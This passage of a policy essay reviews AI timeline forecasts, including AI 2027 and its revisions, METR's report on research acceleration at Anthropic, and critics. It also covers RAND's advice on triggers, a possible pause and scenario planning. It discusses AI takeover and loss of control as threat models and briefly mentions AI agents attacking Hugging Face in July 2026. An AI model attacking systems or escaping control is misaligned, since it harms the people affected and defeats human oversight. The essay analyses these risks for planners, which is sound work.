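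Sarma and colleagues, whose RAND study gives the fullest official-style advice on such forecasts, describe Kokotajlo as moving his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030. Measured from his median, the shift is closer to two years than three.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the December update, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the authors' previous model had, largely because it predicted that AI would speed up research less before that point. Kokotajlo wrote, in a post quoted by Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, that their estimates were already later than 2027 at publication and had since moved a little later. Journalists correctly reported that the estimates had moved later, but were wrong about how far. The authors are partly to blame, since they put 2027 in the title and took seven months to add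 the note.

### How the scenario has fared

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, scored each measurable prediction that the AI 2027 scenario made for 2025. A score of 1 means that progress was as fast as predicted, and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the takeoff that the scenario sets in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or later if growth in computing power slows. In July 2026 they revised the figure to about 75%, which by the same arithmetic gives roughly August 2027 to late 2028.

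"AI 2027" deserves credit for making predictions that people can check. But its authors graded the predictions themselves, and the result depends on how they averaged the scores. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The accuracy of the 2025 predictions is also weak evidence for those about late 2027, just as emissions in 2020 were weak evidence for RCP8.5 in 2100. Many people who think superintelligence is decades away would also have predicted better coding assistants in 2025.

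The authors' own forecasts have moved in both directions since the launch:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | New model puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Forecasts become slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moves from about 2030 to 2027 |

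The rows use different milestones, so they don't form a single series. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) counts coding as fully automated when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. The November milestone is an AI that can take over AI research.

Part of the April change came from new measurements of *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. The authors now thought the time horizon was doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought full automation required from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. With a steady four-month doubling, that judgement alone brings the date of full automation forward by about six months.

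The November change followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and Anthropic is a leading AI company. After 11 weeks of research inside the company, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

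This contradicted the assumption that had led the authors to push back their forecasts in December. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi reports that Kokotajlo had given such an acceleration about a 4% chance. The authors now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

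METR's report is important evidence, but outsiders can't check much of it because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

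OpenAI published richer data on its own research the following week and found only a small increase in the pace on a similar measure, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks, and that the gap is growing. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because the company hasn't released enough. He and METR could both be right if Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI and Google, or if its gains are mostly on well-defined tasks.

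### Is the scenario worth using?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, called *AI 2027* "a work of fiction, not a work of science". In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he grants that events could go exactly as described, but considers it vastly more likely that they won't. The same is true of any detailed story, so planners can infer little from it about the chance that AI will escape control in some way within a few years.

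Marcus has a better argument about how people used the scenario. He thinks it worked as marketing for AI companies, which raise money by persuading investors that AGI is close, and that podcasts spread it with little dissent. He also reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was annoyed to learn of the later dates. Marcus goes too far in claiming that the country built its entire AI policy around the idea, and he offers little evidence for it. His confidence that AGI wouldn't come this decade also looks less justified now that the forecast has returned to 2027.

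The pseudonymous blogger titotal attacked the mathematics in June 2025. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, had projected the growth of time horizons, and in one version of their model each doubling took 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the next takes 3.6, then 3.24, and the total for infinitely many doublings is

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

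Because each doubling takes less time than the last, an AI reaches an infinite time horizon within 40 months, however short its horizon is today. Suppose one AI can do one-hour tasks and another can do only 15-minute ones. If the doubling time stayed constant, the weaker AI would reach 2,000-hour tasks, about a year of work, 8 months after the stronger one. With shrinking doubling times, it is only about two and a half months behind. The result depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve, and titotal argued that neither the data nor the theory justified that assumption.

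Lifland replied that growth might well speed up, because an AI that can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that each doubling should take 10% less time. Lifland and his co-authors replaced the model in December 2025. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) listed this disagreement among the method's "huge weaknesses", because it can lead to vastly different dates, and added two other methods. Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025), whose company had worked on the project, had already published their dissent on launch day in *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*.

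Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, questioned the race ending, in which AI becomes able to invent devastating weapons while people's defences barely improve. He argued that the same technology should give people better air filters, faster detection of new diseases and more secure software. If he is right, governments can reduce the danger by building defences, even if they can't slow AI down.

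A defender of the scenario can reply that inventing an air filter is much quicker than fitting one in every building. People would also rely on AI to design and run many of these defences, which would not help if that AI were misaligned. The reply is strong against defences that take ten years to install but weak against stockpiles of masks, which would also be useful in an ordinary pandemic. A planner can treat Buterin's point as a reason to start on defences early without accepting that they would be enough.

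Other critics, such as Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are more concerned that a short timeline leaves out futures in which AI develops slowly. His institute has warned about superintelligence for two decades, and he takes the danger in *AI 2027* very seriously, but he also wants plans for those slower futures. A movement that uses up its money and political influence by 2027 would have little of either left in 2035.

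After METR's report, thezvi argued that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, and also bad if it fails when events take longer. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, because organisations take a long time to adopt even useful inventions. Whatever the timeline, they favour *resilience*, the ability to absorb and recover from harm. Examples include fixing software weaknesses quickly and having several independent defences against an attack. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because a mistake by one of them could then affect everyone.

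Resilience is a good choice against cyber attacks and fraud, because a country can recover from them, but it works less well against a permanent loss of control, from which there may be no recovery. The disagreement over resilience is therefore about the kind of disaster as much as the date of superintelligence. Secure hospital computers should matter even to someone who expects superintelligence in 2028, and a person who expects it in 2045 may still want to prevent an irreversible takeover.

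### RAND's advice

In a 2026 study, Sarma and colleagues try to give officials advice that doesn't depend on settling when advanced AI will arrive. Three language models wrote most of the draft, which the human researchers directed, checked and revised. Readers can still judge the arguments for themselves, but the models' role is a reason to check the citations.

They advise officials to plan for AI futures that are plausible, consequential and demanding, much as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on its probability. The comparison works for contingency plans, which cost little to write, but less well for expensive measures. Preparations for such a war compete for money with everything else the government does, and officials deciding how to divide that money will inevitably consider how likely the war is.

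The study also considers the common argument that preparing too late would be far worse than preparing too early. If advanced AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, the harm could be enormous. If it arrives in 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s has only acquired some expertise and testing equipment early. The counterargument is that early rules can burden small companies, block defensive uses of AI and prevent research whose loss nobody can measure. Sarma and colleagues warn that the argument for preparing early could justify almost any precaution if taken to extremes.

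One approach is to sort policies by how much they depend on when AGI arrives. Some are worthwhile whenever it arrives, such as hiring officials who understand AI. Others, such as strict near-term safety requirements, make sense only if it arrives soon, and officials should say so and review them as evidence comes in. Different kinds of policy should also depend on different evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI can do in tests, before anyone sells it, while help for workers can mostly wait for observed effects on jobs.

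### Three policies

A law giving independent evaluators access to AI companies' internal systems easily passes the RAND test. It would cost little, and officials need accurate information whether AGI is two years away or twenty. The case grew stronger in 2026, when METR could study Anthropic only because the company agreed, and Anthropic decided what the public could read. Mother Jones notes that one of the report's co-authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. Anthropic's worry about giving competitors a recipe is reasonable, but a law could let government examiners see the evidence without publishing it.

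A pause in developing the most advanced AI depends much more on the timeline. Suppose a one-year pause costs $300 billion in delayed benefits and would prevent a fifth of the damage from a $30 trillion catastrophe. It is then worth having if the chance of the catastrophe is above 5%. Suppose also that the catastrophe has a 20% chance if very powerful AI arrives soon, and none otherwise. These figures are invented, but forecasters have published chances of arrival that fall on both sides of the threshold:

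| Chance that very powerful AI arrives soon | Chance of catastrophe | Is the pause worth its cost? |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1.2% | No |
| 50% | 10% | Yes |

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* is the source of the table's 6% chance of powerful AI by early 2027. The table's 50% is the middle of the AI Futures Project's new range for the probability of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028. The definitions and deadlines differ, so the two forecasters disagree less than the table suggests. The table still shows why the date matters for a pause but hardly matters for evaluators' access.

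A government can prepare for a pause without starting one. An agreement between rival countries needs a way to verify that nobody is secretly training a more powerful AI, and much of the technology for this doesn't exist yet. Developing it now would keep a pause possible, just as storing vaccine in 1976 would have kept vaccination possible. Political support is also uncertain. Anthropic's chief executive called for an industry-wide slowdown in September 2026, and several competitors supported him, but President Trump did not.

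To help people who lose their jobs to AI, Parliament could pass a law now that starts extra unemployment benefits automatically when unemployment rises by a set amount. The computer systems to pay them would also be built in advance. Sarma and colleagues estimate that building such systems takes years, so waiting for mass layoffs would mean helping too late. If AI spread slowly, the same system would still be useful in an ordinary recession. On the shortest timelines, it might not be ready, and sudden, permanent unemployment would overwhelm benefits designed for people between jobs.

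### Have the triggers been met?

The RAND study suggests two signs that should make officials reconsider any plan that assumes a long timeline: AI completing several-week software projects by itself, and AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research.

METR's figure of 80% doesn't meet the second trigger, because it is AI's share of the acceleration in progress, not of the research itself. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI accounts for about 38% of current progress. Even that isn't the share of research that AI has automated, because much of the gain comes from people using AI as an assistant. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, noting METR's conclusion that AI can't yet, on its own, make the most important contributions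 to training models.

Anthropic staff using its best internal model gave a much higher estimate, reporting that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Such reports are poor evidence for a trigger. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. If everyone at Anthropic really did 12 times as much useful work, we would also expect progress to have more than doubled, unless something else, such as computing power, is limiting it.

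The first trigger is also hard to judge, because the study doesn't specify which projects count or how often the AI must succeed. An AI that completes half of its three-week projects could be useful to a company that checks its work, but it would be too unreliable to be left in charge of a power station. If Naam is right about real work at OpenAI and Google, the trigger hasn't been met there, though it might be met on a benchmark of tidy tasks.

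On the public evidence, neither trigger has clearly been met. Waiting for them before reconsidering a long-timeline plan would still be a mistake. A review takes little effort, and METR's report, the forecasters' response and the AI agents' attack on the software company Hugging Face in July 2026 are enough to justify one.

The study also recommends explicit triggers, but later warns against treating its indicators as "trip wires", because AI has passed one remarkable milestone after another without much change in policy. That history could equally be a reason to make triggers firmer. The Thames planners named the indicators, the people who would measure them and the dates for reviewing them. An AI trigger could be similarly specific. For example, a government institute could test each new model on 50 unpublished three-week projects, and ministers would have to review their plans within a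 month if a model completed 40 of them.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

AI policy has a further problem in that forecasts can affect what they predict, which is mostly not true in flood planning. Sarma and colleagues point out that a forecast of rapid AI progress can speed up progress by attracting money and talented people, while a pessimistic one can slow it by driving them away. Their example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. Chip makers used it as a schedule because they expected to lose customers if they fell behind.

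*AI 2027* may persuade some readers that governments should slow AI down, and others that the United States must beat China to it. Its forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so a successful slowdown wouldn't prove them wrong, just as the lack of major computer failures in January 2000 didn't prove that the Y2K repairs had been unnecessary.

A scenario about the economy seemed to move share prices in February 2026. Citrini Research, a small firm that sells investment analysis, published a memo written as though from June 2028. In the story, AI replaces so many office workers that unemployment passes 10%, people stop spending and the stock market crashes. Citrini called it "a scenario, not a prediction". American share prices, including those of some companies named in the story, fell on the next trading day, and many commentators blamed the memo.

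Investors that day were also reacting to new tariffs that President Trump had announced, and Anthropic's published claim that its AI could modernise old business software hurt shares in IBM. To separate these effects, a researcher could compare the companies that Citrini named with similar ones that it didn't. If the named companies fell by 6% and the others by 2%, the memo might explain up to four percentage points of the fall. A drop in the whole market is much harder to attribute.

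Even if the memo caused shares to fall, investors may not have mistaken it for a forecast. Suppose they had put the chance of a 40% crash at 1%, and reading the memo led them to raise it to 3%. Shares would then be worth about 0.8% less, though investors would still think a crash very unlikely. Selling would be sensible if the memo gave them good reason to raise their estimate, whether or not it was labeled a forecast.

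### Scenarios that recommend

The AI Futures Project's next big scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), was presented in July as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid an AI race. Companies publish their AI research, governments check that everyone complies, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

*AI 2040*, by AI Futures Project, forecasts that smarter-than-human AI will probably arrive within one to ten years, and 2040 is the date to which the group hopes governments can delay it. Its title could mislead people in the opposite direction from that of *AI 2027*, because someone who sees both may think that the group has moved its forecast back by 13 years. The scenario is partly a recommendation, but it also presents the effects of the agreement as predictions.

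AI Futures Project wrote its scenario partly to test its own policy proposals, a practice it calls *scenario scrutiny*. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes this as trying to write a plausible story in which a proposal makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether each government or company would behave that way. A proposal has a serious problem if nobody can write such a story, but having one is only a minimum standard.

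The method has already improved one plan. In an early draft, the United States and China agreed to pause AI development, but the authors realised neither country could verify that the other had stopped. They added a crash programme to develop verification technology earlier in the story, and gave that work higher priority in their actual recommendations. This is a good use of a scenario because the discovery is useful even if the rest of the story is very unlikely.

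Their example of legal liability for AI companies shows how the method can mislead. In *AI 2027*, the threat of lawsuits does nothing to stop two companies racing to build an AI that may kill everyone, so liability looks nearly useless. It could do a lot of good in a world where courts still function and the main danger is criminals misusing AI. The authors accept this. A planner who tests every proposal against the same story will favour whatever works in that story, much as the minister's choice depended on whether her table included an extreme outbreak.

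The group acknowledges that anchoring too much on one scenario may be the biggest risk, and that writing a detailed story can make its authors overestimate its likelihood. It therefore recommends policies that would also work in many other plausible scenarios. Tóth Csaba, a commenter on the launch post, pointed out that *AI 2040* assumes politicians will come to see AI much as safety researchers do, and that it leaves out the possibility that the American government takes over the AI companies. A second scenario could test whether the plan would still work in that case.

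In 2025, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published five scenarios for advanced AI, ranging from a rapid takeoff to a plateau. Presenting five scenarios together makes it harder to mistake any one of them for the forecast, and lets officials check whether a policy works in more than one. For instance, access for evaluators would be useful in both a takeoff and a plateau, while an immediate pause would be a serious mistake in a plateau. But officials can't use the set to decide how much to spend on each future, since that depends on how likely each one is.
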